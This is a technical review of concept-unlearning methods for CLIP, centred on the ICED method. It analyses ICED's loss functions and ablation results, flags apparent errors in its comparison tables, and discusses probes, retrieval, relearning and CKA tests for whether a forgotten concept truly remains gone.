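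Larger dictionaries worked better. With P2P-Zero, increasing the number of concepts from 5 to 30 lowered the change in appearance from 135.6 to 72.9 and slightly improved the match. A likely reason is that in a very small dictionary, the "cat" atom also has to account for the fur, the pose and the sofa, which makes its weight too large. The extra concepts added little time, since the decomposition took 0.15 seconds of the 39 that P2P-Zero needed for an edit.

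To remove a concept, Luo and colleagues replace its atom with a "null" atom made from empty sentences. This keeps the edited vector closer to ones the diffusion model can handle than setting the weight to zero would. Their average results combine replacement, addition and removal, so they don't show how well removal works by itself. Luo and colleagues also expect difficulty with edits that move objects or change their number, such as turning two cats into three.

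## Changing the model itself so that it forgets a concept

Removing a concept from CLIP for every user requires changing the model's parameters. The cleanest way would be to retrain CLIP without the relevant images, but OpenAI has not released the training data, and retraining is expensive. Unlearning methods therefore fine-tune the trained model. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) gives the usual objective as a weighted sum of a loss on the forget set, a loss on the retained set, and a regulariser.

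### Why forgetting whole images does damage

A simple way to make CLIP forget aeroplanes is to train its encoder to lower the cosine similarity between every photograph labelled "airplane" and the word. But the photographs also show sky and runways, and the loss isn't specific to the aeroplane, so the encoder can lower the similarity by altering any feature the photographs share.

Making a model forget one concept can severely reduce its accuracy on others. In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a method called gradient ascent to train CLIP to do worse on pictures of marmosets. Accuracy on marmosets fell from 51.0% to 0%, but accuracy on three other kinds of monkey also fell, from 54.7% to 0.9%, and accuracy on ImageNet as a whole fell from 59.8% to 32.2%.

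Kravets and Namboodiri (2024), in *Zero-Shot Class Unlearning in CLIP with Synthetic Samples*, found a milder version of the problem that points more directly to shared features. Their method generates synthetic images of a class and trains CLIP to forget them. When they generated the images from the class name alone, average accuracy on the other classes in the same dataset barely changed, from 64.8% to 64.4%. Accuracy fell to 60.9% when they used fuller descriptions, such as one that mentioned a Pekinese's long, flowing fur. Kravets and Namboodiri suggest that the method had also suppressed features shared with other classes, such as the fur.

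ICED tries to prevent this by training the encoder to produce a specific embedding for each image in the forget set. Lin and colleagues build that embedding from the image's concept weights, leaving out the words for the target concept.

### How ICED retrains the image encoder

The method has two stages. The first builds the vocabulary, decomposes every image in the forget set with the original encoder, and stores the weights w. The second uses the stored weights to retrain the image encoder f_v. The text encoder f_t stays frozen, so the word vectors in the dictionary C don't change during training.

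Each image x in the forget set has two reconstructions:

ẑ = σ(Cw + μ_img)

z̃ = σ(C(m ⊙ w) + μ_img)

Here σ scales a vector to length one and μ_img is the image mean. The mask m is 0 for the target and its synonyms and 1 for every other word. This corrects the printed formula, which swaps the two values. The operator ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. For a photograph of an aeroplane on a runway, ẑ contains both "airplane" and "runway", while z̃ contains only "runway".

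Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The averages in the first two run over the forget set, and the average in the third runs over the retained set:

L_forget = average of cos(ẑ, f_v(x) − ẑ)

L_intra = average of ‖f_v(x) − z̃‖²

L_global = −average of log softmax(f_v(x)·f_t(y)/τ)

L_total = 0.5 L_forget + 95 L_intra + 0.075 L_global

L_forget is meant to separate the target from the rest of the image. L_intra pulls the image's embedding towards the version without the target, to preserve the other content. L_global applies CLIP's contrastive loss to each retained image and its text y, with τ as the temperature.

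Lin and colleagues train for five epochs on one graphics card, in batches of 192 images. The learning rate is about 10⁻⁶ for CIFAR-10 and 10⁻⁷ for ImageNet.

The selectivity theorem keeps the residual, but z̃ omits it. L_intra therefore also trains the encoder to drop whatever the vocabulary cannot express, such as a fence when the vocabulary has no word for it.

### What the forgetting loss rewards

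Lin and colleagues say that L_forget makes the target independent of the remaining content. The printed formula does something else. Write f for f_v(x), and suppose that f and ẑ both have length one and are at an angle θ to each other. Then:

1. The dot product is ẑ·(f − ẑ) = cos θ − 1 = −2 sin²(θ/2).
2. The length of the difference is ‖f − ẑ‖ = √(2 − 2cos θ) = 2 sin(θ/2).
3. Dividing the first by the second gives cos(ẑ, f − ẑ) = −sin(θ/2).

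The loss therefore depends only on the angle between the image's embedding and its reconstruction.

| Angle θ | L_forget |
|---|---|
| 30° | −0.26 |
| 60° | −0.50 |
| 90° | −0.71 |
| 180° | −1.00 |

Minimising L_forget increases the angle, so it pushes the embedding f away from ẑ until the two point in opposite directions. The loss was meant to produce independence, which would mean a cosine of zero, but the cosine approaches zero only as f approaches ẑ.

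The words that go into ẑ determine what the encoder forgets, and the paper is inconsistent about which words those are. In its text, ẑ is built from all the concept weights. The loss then pushes the embedding away from "runway" and "sky" as much as from "airplane", although L_intra pulls it back towards the background words. The combined effect could still be selective, because nothing pulls the embedding back towards "airplane".

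In the paper's summary of the algorithm, ẑ instead represents the target concepts. Under this more selective description, the formula still adds the image mean, which would make up most of the vector. For example, if the target's weighted atoms add up to a vector of length 0.3, at right angles to a mean of length 0.55, then after scaling, ẑ has a cosine of 0.88 with the mean and 0.48 with the target. The loss would then mainly push the embedding away from the average image. The result −sin(θ/2) holds for both descriptions of ẑ, because it requires only that ẑ has length one.

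A loss that matched the stated aim would leave out the mean. For example, it could penalise the dot product between the centred embedding and the target's weighted atoms until that product reached zero.

### Which loss removes the target

L_intra can also cause forgetting, because z̃ contains no target words. With the printed weights, it should cause nearly all of it. If φ is the angle between f and z̃, then 95 L_intra equals 190(1 − cos φ), whose slope is 190 sin φ. The slope of 0.5 L_forget is never steeper than 0.25, so the two balance when sin φ is at most 0.25/190. An encoder that minimised these two terms exactly would therefore put each image less than 0.1 degrees from z̃, almost exactly where L_intra alone would put it.

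The code may behave differently, because Lin and colleagues call L_intra a mean squared error, and PyTorch's standard function of that name averages over the coordinates instead of summing them. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP (RN50), with 1,024 coordinates, averaging would cut the effective weight from 95 to 0.093, and the forgetting loss would then be strong. If ẑ and z̃ were nearly the same, the best embedding would be about 85 degrees from both. For the ResNet-101 version (RN101), with 512 coordinates, the angle would be about 39 degrees.

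The tuning experiments don't show clearly which version the code uses. Results hardly changed when Lin and colleagues varied the weight of L_intra, as one would expect if L_intra dominates at every setting they tried. But raising the weight of L_forget generally lowered the target's accuracy further, which suggests L_forget does matter.

### What each loss contributed in the experiments

The ablation on CIFAR-10 removed "airplane" from RN50 with different combinations of the losses. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent. "Retained" means the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, and Food is a dataset of dishes not used in the training.

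| Losses used | Airplane | Retained | Food | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 54.10 | 66.61 | 76.49 | 53.81 |
| Forget | 0.00 | 40.53 | 71.61 | 41.80 |
| Forget and intra | 0.00 | 55.92 | 75.70 | 49.60 |
| Forget and global | 0.00 | 70.92 | 65.97 | 41.81 |
| All three | 1.20 | 74.61 | 74.67 | 52.04 |

The forgetting loss alone removed the target but also lowered scores by 26 points on the retained classes and 12 on ImageNet. This is expected, because the loss pushes embeddings away from everything in their reconstructions.

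L_global mainly helped with the nine classes it trained on. Adding it to the forgetting loss left ImageNet accuracy unchanged and lowered Food accuracy by more than five points. L_intra recovered most of the lost accuracy on ImageNet and nearly all of it on Food, even though it uses only pictures of aeroplanes. This recovery is the paper's best evidence that the concept weights are useful.

Every run in the ablation includes L_forget. Lin and colleagues call it the main source of forgetting, but L_intra and L_global might have removed the target by themselves. A run with only those two would show whether the method needs a loss that works against its stated aim.

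Too high a sparsity penalty also weakened forgetting. If the penalty removes every weight, ẑ and z̃ both become the scaled image mean, and the training goals contain no information about the target. Raising the weight of L_global weakened forgetting too, gradually increasing accuracy on both the target and the retained classes.

### How the average score works

Lin and colleagues summarise each experiment in one average score, following Zhang and colleagues. Each accuracy after unlearning is divided by the accuracy before and capped at 100%. The target counts as 100 minus its percentage, so a lower accuracy on the target raises the score. For "airplane" and RN50, the calculation is:

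| Test | Before | After | Uncapped percentage | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 54.10 | 1.20 | 2.2 | 97.78 |
| Retained classes | 66.61 | 74.61 | 112.0 | 100.00 |
| All of CIFAR-10 | 65.37 | 67.27 | 102.9 | 100.00 |
| Food | 76.49 | 74.67 | 97.6 | 97.62 |
| STL (common objects) | 93.75 | 89.70 | 95.7 | 95.68 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.83 | 24.34 | 94.2 | 94.23 |
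| ImageNet | 53.81 | 52.04 | 96.7 | 96.71 |

The last column adds up to 682.02, and dividing by seven gives the published 97.43.

Because the score is capped, it leaves out an eight-point gain on the retained classes. This gain reflects extra training rather than preserved knowledge, since L_global trains the encoder on labelled pictures of those nine classes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on the retained CIFAR-10 pictures raised accuracy on them from 70.4% to 92.6%, while accuracy on Food fell to 1.1%. Extra training can therefore mask damage to the original knowledge, and a capped score of 100 cannot show whether that happened. Comparing ICED with a model that had the same extra training but no forgetting would help separate the effects of training and forgetting.

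The score also gives too little weight to forgetting. The target is only one of seven entries, so a method that did nothing would score 600/7, or 85.7. In the "airplane" test on RN50, the rival method CLIP-LIP raised accuracy on the target from 54.10% to 67.80% and still scored 82.08. The entry for all of CIFAR-10 includes the target class, so it penalises successful forgetting. A model that forgot aeroplanes completely and kept its accuracy on everything else would get 91.7 on that entry and 98.8 overall.

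### Results against other methods

ICED had the highest average score in all eight published comparisons, which cover two CIFAR-10 classes and two kinds of ImageNet animal, each with two versions of CLIP. For the animals, the three retained classes are related animals, such as other turtles. Lin and colleagues call Zhang and colleagues' method TIFS.

| Target, model | Target accuracy | Retained accuracy | ICED score | CLIP-LIP score | TIFS score |
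|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, RN50 | 54.10 → 1.20 | 66.61 → 74.61 | 97.43 | 82.08 | 88.84 |
| Airplane, RN101 | 70.60 → 0.00 | 75.39 → 82.76 | 96.76 | 95.72 | 86.20 |
| Truck, RN50 | 84.80 → 1.60 | 63.20 → 70.63 | 95.40 | 86.91 | 79.18 |
| Truck, RN101 | 81.60 → 0.00 | 74.17 → 80.30 | 93.97 | 90.63 | 86.66 |
| Box turtle, RN50 | 68.00 → 1.20 | 48.67 → 50.68 | 94.56 | 91.98 | 91.01 |
| Box turtle, RN101 | 80.00 → 2.00 | 54.67 → 53.67 | 96.74 | 95.96 | 89.14 |
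| Red fox, RN50 | 48.00 → 0.00 | 38.67 → 49.99 | 95.98 | 89.97 | 85.92 |
| Red fox, RN101 | 52.00 → 1.00 | 46.67 → 54.98 | 97.82 | 94.46 | 94.05 |

ICED clearly stops CLIP from recognising the target in the standard test, without the collapse that gradient ascent causes. Its lead over the other methods is less certain.

With RN101, CLIP-LIP came close to ICED on two of the four targets. In the box turtle test, both methods left 2.00% accuracy on the target, and their scores differ by 0.78. ICED kept more accuracy on the three other turtle classes (53.67% against 50.84%), while CLIP-LIP did slightly better on STL and ObjectNet. If the test set was ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 pictures per class, the turtle difference is about four pictures. Lin and colleagues average three runs but don't report how much the runs varied.

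The TIFS scores have a more serious problem. For "airplane" on RN50, Zhang and colleagues had published percentages of 9.3 for the target class, 92.5 for the retained classes, 85.2 for Food, 93.2 for STL, 84.0 for ObjectNet and 83.8 for ImageNet. The TIFS row in the ICED paper matches all six to within rounding, although its starting accuracy on airplanes was 54.10% and theirs was 81.3%. A new run would be very unlikely to reproduce all six, so it looks as if the old percentages were multiplied by the new starting accuracies.

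Some of the ICED paper's numbers also seem to be in the wrong place. Its TIFS percentages for box turtles on RN50 match those that Zhang and colleagues published for marmosets, and its TIFS percentages for red foxes, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test, match those they published for box turtles. For "truck" on RN50, the ICED paper lists TIFS at 61.7% on the retained classes, but the original paper lists TIFS at 86.1% and CLIP-LIP at 61.7%. The comparisons with TIFS are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

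### Three methods without a concept list

Zhang and colleagues designed **TIFS** to forget part of a class, such as Boeing aircraft but not other aircraft, when the only label available is "airplane". It first picks the layers that matter much more for the images to be forgotten than for similar retained images, and trains small add-on matrices in those layers to lower the cosine similarity between the images to be forgotten and their label. It then fine-tunes on the retained images, after altering them slightly so that their statistics resemble those of CLIP's training data. Finally, it averages the new parameters with the original ones, which restores general ability but can bring back the target. In one test on aeroplanes, giving the original parameters more weight raised retained accuracy from 63.2% to 78.7% but target accuracy from 8.8% to 68.8%. After forgetting CIFAR-10's aeroplanes,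 the RN50 model still recognised 49.8% of ImageNet's, compared with 53.6% before, and Zhang and colleagues count this as a success. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, want ICED to remove the concept itself, but they report only overall accuracy on ImageNet, which doesn't show whether their model still recognises aeroplanes there.

**CLIP-LIP.** Kravets and Namboodiri need no real images. They start from random noise and adjust it until CLIP assigns it to the target class. They then add further noise ε to the resulting image x and train both encoders to reduce

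‖f_v(x) − f_v(x + ε)‖/‖ε‖ + ‖f_t(t) − f_v(x + ε)‖/‖ε‖,

where t is the class name in a sentence. The first term makes the image encoder insensitive to the details of the class. The second uses the noisy image to disturb the text encoder, since noise cannot be added to words directly. Training changes only the most relevant layers and stops when accuracy on the artificial images falls below a threshold. With RN50, average accuracy over twelve target classes fell from 66.9% to 4.6%. Changing only the image encoder left it at 60.6%, so they concluded that both encoders must change. ICED's results show that this depends on the loss, because ICED changes only the image encoder and still brings the target close to zero.

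Lin and colleagues cite this method as the source of CLIP-LIP, but their description matches a later method by the same two researchers, *Zero-shot CLIP Class Forgetting via Text-image Space Adaptation* (2025). The later method adapts the shared space without images. In the ICED paper, accuracy on each of the four targets stayed at 33% or higher after CLIP-LIP was applied with RN50. The later method's paper reports complete removal regardless of the image encoder, so CLIP-LIP may have been poorly tuned in the ICED comparison.

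*CLIPErase* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) also combines three losses, but it trains both encoders. One loss lowers the dot product between each forget image and its text. Another is CLIP's contrastive loss on the retained pairs, as in ICED. The third penalises changes in the output distributions for retained images and texts. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 86.08% to 0%, while accuracy on the retained classes rose from 72.85% to 90.99%, again after training on those classes. But on Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with full-sentence captions, the share of retained captions for which the model ranked the right image first fell from 22.76% to 17.71%. Because CLIPErase changes the text encoder, it also affects image generators that use that encoder. Given captions that mentioned apples among other things, Stable Diffusion produced detectable apples in 2% of its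 pictures, compared with 100% before. ICED leaves the text encoder unchanged, so it would not affect such a generator. Lin and colleagues cite CLIPErase but don't compare ICED with it.

### What the concept list adds

Competing methods also have losses for forgetting and for preserving other knowledge. ICED differs in using L_intra, which gives the encoder a separate goal for each forget image, described in words. A person can read which words the mask removes and correct the list before training. TIFS and CLIPErase have only a label or caption for each image, so they cannot specify which parts of an image to keep.

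The ablation shows that L_intra reduces damage on other datasets, but not that the words are responsible, since any goal close to the original embedding would probably limit how far the encoder drifts. A simpler goal would be f − (t·f)t, scaled back to length one, where f is the original embedding and t is the target's text vector, also of length one. This removes only the component of f along t. It needs no vocabulary, language model calls or sparse solver, and it keeps everything in the embedding that is at right angles to t, including content that has no name. If L_intra worked equally well with this goal, the concept list would add readability but no accuracy.

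Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing CLIP Memories*, show how far this kind of projection can go without any training. They look for a matrix W that changes image embeddings as little as possible while shrinking the text vectors of the forgotten classes, T_f, and preserving those of the retained classes, T_r:

minimise ‖W − I‖² + λ‖W T_f‖² + μ‖W T_r − T_r‖².

The solution is a formula that needs only the class names:

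W = (I + μT_r T_rᵀ)(I + λT_f T_fᵀ + μT_r T_rᵀ)⁻¹.

Removing 40% of a dataset's classes at once from CLIP ViT-B/32 cut accuracy on the forgotten Caltech101 classes from 83.76% to 0%, while accuracy on the retained classes fell only from 95.13% to 94.44%. Dog breeds were harder to separate, and retained accuracy fell from 60.18% to 50.30%. W is invertible for any finite λ and μ, so the edited embedding still contains all the original information, and someone who knew W could recover it. ICED changes the encoder itself and has no such simple inverse, which may be an advantage, but Lin and colleagues don't test this.

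*Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) presents another strong competitor, which changes a single layer of CLIP using gradients computed from the forget set. For seven ImageNet classes, including castles and school buses, it reduced accuracy on the target class to 0% and accuracy on the remaining classes by 0.03% to 2.03%. The ICED paper also cites this method but doesn't compare ICED with it, and the two papers' published figures are for different models and classes.

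Lin and colleagues also do not measure how well the edited model keeps the background concepts of a forget image, which is the benefit that motivates ICED. They illustrate the benefit with an example, but their accuracy figures all come from recognising the main object in a picture. A direct test would take photographs labelled with several things, use each method to make the model forget "airplane", and measure how well the model still recognises the runways and people in the aeroplane photographs. ICED should have its clearest advantage on this test, provided that its vocabulary includes words for runways and people.

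## Testing whether the concept is gone and what else was damaged

Unlearning papers usually judge removal by zero-shot accuracy on the target's name. ICED reduces this accuracy to at most 2% on every published target. But the measure compares each image with only a few text vectors, so the image embeddings may still contain everything needed to recognise the target. Anyone deciding whether to accept the edited model therefore needs more evidence.

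### Why low accuracy on the class name proves little

Accuracy counts only the highest score. Suppose a photograph of an airplane has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with "airplane" and 0.24 with "ship". An edit that lowers the first to 0.23 makes the answer wrong. If the same happens with every airplane photograph, accuracy on airplanes falls to 0% even though "airplane" is still the model's second guess. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* describes a stricter measure that checks whether the right name is among the model's k best guesses. It works better with ImageNet's 1,000 classes than with CIFAR-10's ten, where five random guesses would include the right name half the time.

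The embeddings can also differ in ways that no class score reflects. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove this for a classifier that multiplies an embedding h by a matrix W to get its class scores. If a nonzero vector v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to every aeroplane's embedding changes the embeddings but none of the scores. With ten class names, W has ten rows, while CLIP RN50's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so at least 1,014 dimensions have no effect on the ranking.

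An accuracy of exactly 0% can even be a sign that the model still has some knowledge of the concept. If the edited model labels some birds "airplane" but never gives that label to an aeroplane, its embeddings must distinguish those birds from aeroplanes. A table of true classes against predicted classes would show this, using the same predictions as the accuracy score.

### Other words and other pictures

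The first test repeats zero-shot classification with synonyms, narrower names and different phrasings, such as "jet", "Boeing 747" or "a plane in the sky". It detects edits that broke the link with only one phrase. For ICED, the most informative words to test are those not in the mask.

The clearest published measurements of how question wording affects forgetting scores come from generative vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 13 unlearning methods with several versions of the same questions. The single-layer gradient method mentioned earlier scored 95.67 out of 100 for forgetting on the original questions but only 11.33 on discriminative ones, which generally ask a model to choose or judge an answer instead of producing one. Another method's score fell from 94.00 to 7.00. Among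 the methods that kept their other knowledge, the most robust fell only from 99.67 to 96.00. The size of the effect may differ for CLIP, which doesn't answer questions.

Testing on different pictures matters as much as testing with different words. Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues (*Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, 2025) tried to remove the concept of dogs from a small CLIP model by pushing the embeddings of dog pictures and their captions apart. Zero-shot accuracy on dogs fell from 66.4% to 21.2% on CIFAR-10, but the edited model still recognised 83.1% of the dogs on STL10, which has larger pictures.

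ICED's published figures point to the same problem. STL10 has ten equally large classes, and one of them is aeroplanes. After the RN101 model had forgotten CIFAR-10's aeroplanes completely, its accuracy on STL10 was 92.85%. A model that recognised none of the aeroplanes in STL10 could score at most 90%, even with no other mistakes. It must therefore still have recognised at least 28.5% of them. If its accuracy on the other nine classes stayed near the original 96.46%, the share was about 60%:

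(92.85 − 0.9 × 96.46)/0.1 ≈ 60.

Lin and colleagues use STL10 to test whether knowledge is preserved, but STL10 includes an aeroplane class, so any forgetting of aeroplanes counts as damage in their average score. Reporting the score for that class separately would show how much of the concept is gone.

### A linear probe and a search by example

A linear probe tests for the target concept without using any text. The tester freezes the edited encoder, embeds labelled images, trains a linear classifier on the embeddings and measures its accuracy on new images. The classifier can use any direction in the embedding, so it detects information that the edit only disconnected from the class name. The test requires training a new classifier on the edited embeddings, which the CelebA experiment described earlier did not do.

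In Pujol Vidal and colleagues' edited CLIP, a probe recognised 85.2% of CIFAR-10's dogs, compared with 89.9% for the other classes. When they repeated the experiment with MERU, a similar model that places embeddings in a curved space, zero-shot accuracy on dogs fell from 94.6% to 0.0%, but the probe still scored 85.5%. They conclude that their method mainly disconnects images from text and leaves the visual features in place. Each result comes from a single run, and they don't report a probe on a model that had never seen dogs.

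That comparison matters because embeddings can separate a class that the model was never trained on. Yong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 without aeroplanes. A probe trained on all ten classes still recognised 45.14% of the aeroplanes, presumably by using features learnt from other objects. The target accuracy for an edited model should therefore be that of a model never trained on the concept, rather than zero. CLIP learns from far more varied pictures, so its target could be much higher than 45%.

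*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) uses a simpler version of the probe that predicts only whether an image belongs to the forgotten classes. This version suits a single concept. With equal numbers of target and other images, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Image-to-image retrieval then checks whether photographs of the target concept still lie close together. The tester embeds one aeroplane photograph, ranks a mixed collection by cosine similarity to it, and counts the aeroplanes among the first 20 results. The original model's result is the upper reference, and the share of aeroplanes in the collection is the chance level. Retrieval is less sensitive than a probe because it can't give more weight to a faint but useful direction. But if retrieval still works, anyone with one example photograph could use the model to find more.

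*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) measures whether a class is gone by averaging the embeddings of a few target images and classifying new images by their distance from that average. For CLIP, the published evidence is mostly visual. In Pujol Vidal and colleagues' two-dimensional plots, dog pictures still formed their own cluster after unlearning. Such plots distort distances, so a retrieval score would be stronger evidence.

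### How fast the knowledge returns

Brief retraining tests whether an edit removed knowledge or only suppressed it. The tester trains a copy of the edited model on a few images of the target class, then records how quickly it recognizes that class again and whether it still recognizes the other classes. Fast recovery suggests suppression only if the copy relearns the class faster than a model learning it for the first time.

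Yong and colleagues ran this test with five aeroplane images and counted the epochs until accuracy on new aeroplanes reached 90%. The table shows the results alongside those from their other tests. Its similarity column, explained below, compares each model with versions retrained without aeroplanes.

| Model | Aeroplane accuracy | Probe accuracy | Similarity to retrained models | Epochs to recover |
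|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.20% | 0.580 | – |
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0.00% | 45.14% | 0.800 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 46.02% | 0.517 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| SSD | 0.00% | 70.24% | 0.603 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.24% | 0.630 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 74.68% | 0.087 | Not reached (0 of 3 runs) |

All four unlearning methods look perfect or nearly perfect in the first column. SCRUB also passes the probe, but its forgotten class recovered fastest during retraining, by which time accuracy on the other classes had fallen to 0%. With Amnesiac, a probe can still read much of the class, but retraining did not recover it within the time allowed. Because the two tests disagree on these methods, neither can replace the other.

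Results elsewhere vary just as much. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) retrained an edited multimodal language model on 20% of the forgotten images, and accuracy rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. In *UNO* (2025), which compared edited image generators with retrained ones, every edited model resisted relearning handwritten digits better than the retrained model did, but relearned celebrity faces more. These were single runs, but they suggest that results on one dataset are a poor predictor of results on another.

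The result of a retraining test also depends on the retraining method. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) removed the classes of seven datasets from CLIP, which left an average zero-shot accuracy of 3.5% or less. They then compared 14 methods of teaching CLIP from a few images. With 16 images per class, average accuracy ranged from 6.0% to 76.9%. A tester who tried only the weakest method would have concluded that the knowledge was almost impossible to restore. But the 76.9% doesn't show that the knowledge survived removal, because a good method can also teach a class from scratch.

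### Comparison with a model that never saw the target

A never-trained model provides the reference for all these tests. Yong and colleagues trained ten, differing only in their random seeds, to find out how much such models vary among themselves. For each model, they computed the dot products between the embeddings of every pair of images. With the embeddings of n images as the rows of X for one model and Y for another, their similarity measure is

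CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩/(‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

The top line multiplies the two tables of dot products entry by entry and adds up the results. CKA is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale. On aeroplane images, pairs of retrained models scored between about 0.78 and 0.84, and every unlearning method scored clearly below that range. Yong and colleagues point out that a score within the range would not have proved complete forgetting, because CKA can miss differences.

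The test may be too strict for some purposes. A model could be useless for recognising aeroplanes and still arrange its embeddings differently from any retrained model. Amnesiac's score of 0.087 may reflect disruption more than retained knowledge. For a request to delete data, though, the natural standard is that the model behaves as if the data had never been used.

No such reference is available for OpenAI's CLIP, so Kravets and colleagues used a smaller substitute. They trained CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, some with all the classes and some with certain classes left out, and compared the models missing classes with unlearned models. Accuracy after learning from a few images followed a similar trend in both groups. This is encouraging, especially because they used a version of SSD, which left far more of the concept than the reference did in Yong and colleagues' probe. But similar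 learning curves don't rule out remaining knowledge, and a CLIP trained only on ImageNet is much narrower than OpenAI's.

### Damage near the target

An average over many classes can hide severe damage to a few of them. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones and found the largest differences in classes similar to the removed data. The overall scores did not reveal these differences. The sibling test should therefore report each related class separately.

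*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) offers a good design, although it tests image generators. Each of its five targets has ten neighbours, and ten unrelated concepts serve as controls. For "horse", the neighbours include "pony", "donkey" and "zebra", and the controls include "teapot" and "volcano". Damage to only the neighbours means the edit was too broad, while damage to the controls as well probably means it harmed the model in general. Damage was greatest for the targets most entangled with their neighbours.

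Objects that often appear with the target need their own test, because they can look very different from it. *UnHype* (2026) tested this in image generators by erasing "golf ball" and then requesting "a golf club" and "a putting green". For every class tested, replacing the erased concept with an empty prompt preserved related concepts less well than replacing it with a suitable broader concept. The standard score on general captions did not reflect this damage. For a CLIP model edited to remove "aeroplane", one would measure how well it recognises runways with and without an aeroplane in the picture. A drop only when an aeroplane is present suggests that the edit discards the aeroplane's surroundings, while a drop in both cases suggests that it damaged the concept of a runway.

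Transfer datasets test knowledge further from the target concept. They should exclude the target, or the tester should score it separately, as STL10 shows. Kravets and colleagues sensibly use datasets that played no part in the unlearning. They then give less weight to datasets that resemble the forgotten one, because some loss there is expected. This weighting is unhelpful for deployment decisions because it plays down damage where it is most likely.

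### Why the editing vocabulary cannot check the edit

To find side effects that nobody thought to test for, the tester can decompose the same images before and after the edit and look for words whose weights changed. The vocabulary must be chosen independently of the edit, for example by mining it from captions without using the forget set.

Testing for the erased concept with ICED's own vocabulary would be circular. ICED trains the encoder to produce a weighted sum of that vocabulary's atoms without the target words, so decomposing the result with the same atoms mainly checks whether training reached its goal. "Airplane" could disappear from the decomposition even if the embedding still contained the concept in a direction that the vocabulary doesn't cover.

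For example, suppose an edited embedding is 0.95 runway + 0.3 e, where e is a direction typical of aeroplanes but at right angles to every atom in the editing vocabulary. With λ = 0.1 in SpLiCE's formula, that vocabulary gives "runway" a weight of 0.85 and "airplane" zero. An independent vocabulary might include "Boeing", with the vector 0.6 airplane + 0.8 e. Its similarity to the edited embedding is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so it gets a weight of 0.14, revealing aeroplane information that the editing vocabulary missed.

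The opening illustration in Lin and colleagues' paper shows ICED lowering the weights of target concepts and preserving those of the surroundings better than other methods do. They don't say which vocabulary produced the weights. If it was the editing vocabulary, the comparison favours ICED, since only ICED was trained towards that vocabulary's atoms.

The tester should recompute the image mean with the edited encoder and add up the weights of related words. If the method also changed the text encoder, the word vectors will have changed too, and differences between the lists are harder to interpret. A fresh decomposition is better at finding damage than at proving that the concept is gone, because short lists leave much of the embedding in the residual, where the concept may remain.

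### Suppressing a feature can remove more from the wrong data

Even a well-chosen concept can be a poor thing to suppress. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, demonstrated this for models that write text by filling in masked words over several steps. They wanted one such model to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They scored each feature j of a sparse autoencoder by its average squared activation on the forget data minus that on the retained data:

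s_j = average of z_j² on forget data − average of z_j² on retained data.

They took the 64 highest-scoring features at each of three layers and trained the model to shrink its internal vectors along those features' directions.

The score uses activations after the autoencoder's ReLU, but the training penalises the squared length along the feature's direction. Suppose that direction is the unit vector u, and the internal vector is u for a forget example and −2u for a retained one. The ReLU turns the negative value into zero, so the activations are 1 and 0, and the feature seems specific to the forget data. But the squared lengths are 1 and 4, so suppressing the feature removes more from the retained example.

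Seo and Kim found the same reversal in the real model, using 16 new texts of each kind. Positive numbers mean more on the forget data. The two rows have different scales, so only their signs can be compared.

| Forget data minus retained data | Early steps | Middle steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared activations, used for selection | +457 | +364 | +342 |
| Squared length along the directions, used for suppression | −905 | −332 | +946 |

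In a related experiment with one fixed set of directions, strong suppression cut accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.03% to 26.82%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Suppressing random directions also cut accuracy, to 32.36%. In both cases, the model gave empty answers to about 90% of a sample of the questions, so much of the apparent forgetting was a failure to answer.

Deleting concept weights from a SpLiCE list cannot cause this reversal. An image that points away from "airplane" normally has zero weight on that word, so deleting it changes nothing. Edits that shrink a whole direction for every image, such as those made with the matrix that Mishra and colleagues use, can cause it. Centred image embeddings average to about zero, so if some point towards a word, others must point away from it. The effect should usually be small for a rare concept. If a tenth of the images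 have a dot product of 0.45 with "airplane", the rest need to average only −0.05 to balance them. The risk is greater for a concept that applies to half the images, such as "outdoors".

ICED changes parameters that affect every image, so neither calculation applies to it. The direct check is to compute the cosine similarity between each image's old and new embeddings, then compare the average change on forget images with that on retained images.

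Methods with high reported disentanglement scores, such as GRACE, still need these checks. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that most autoencoder features in two language models were sensitive to only one concept, such as tense or sentiment, but that changing one feature often affected several concepts.

### What ICED's tests leave open

| Test | What a poor result reveals | Did Lin and colleagues run it? |
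|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy on the class name | The standard label still works | Yes |
| Synonyms and other wordings | The edit affected only one phrase | No |
| Target images from another dataset | The edit affected only one kind of picture | No separate figures |
| Linear probe | The embeddings still identify the target | No |
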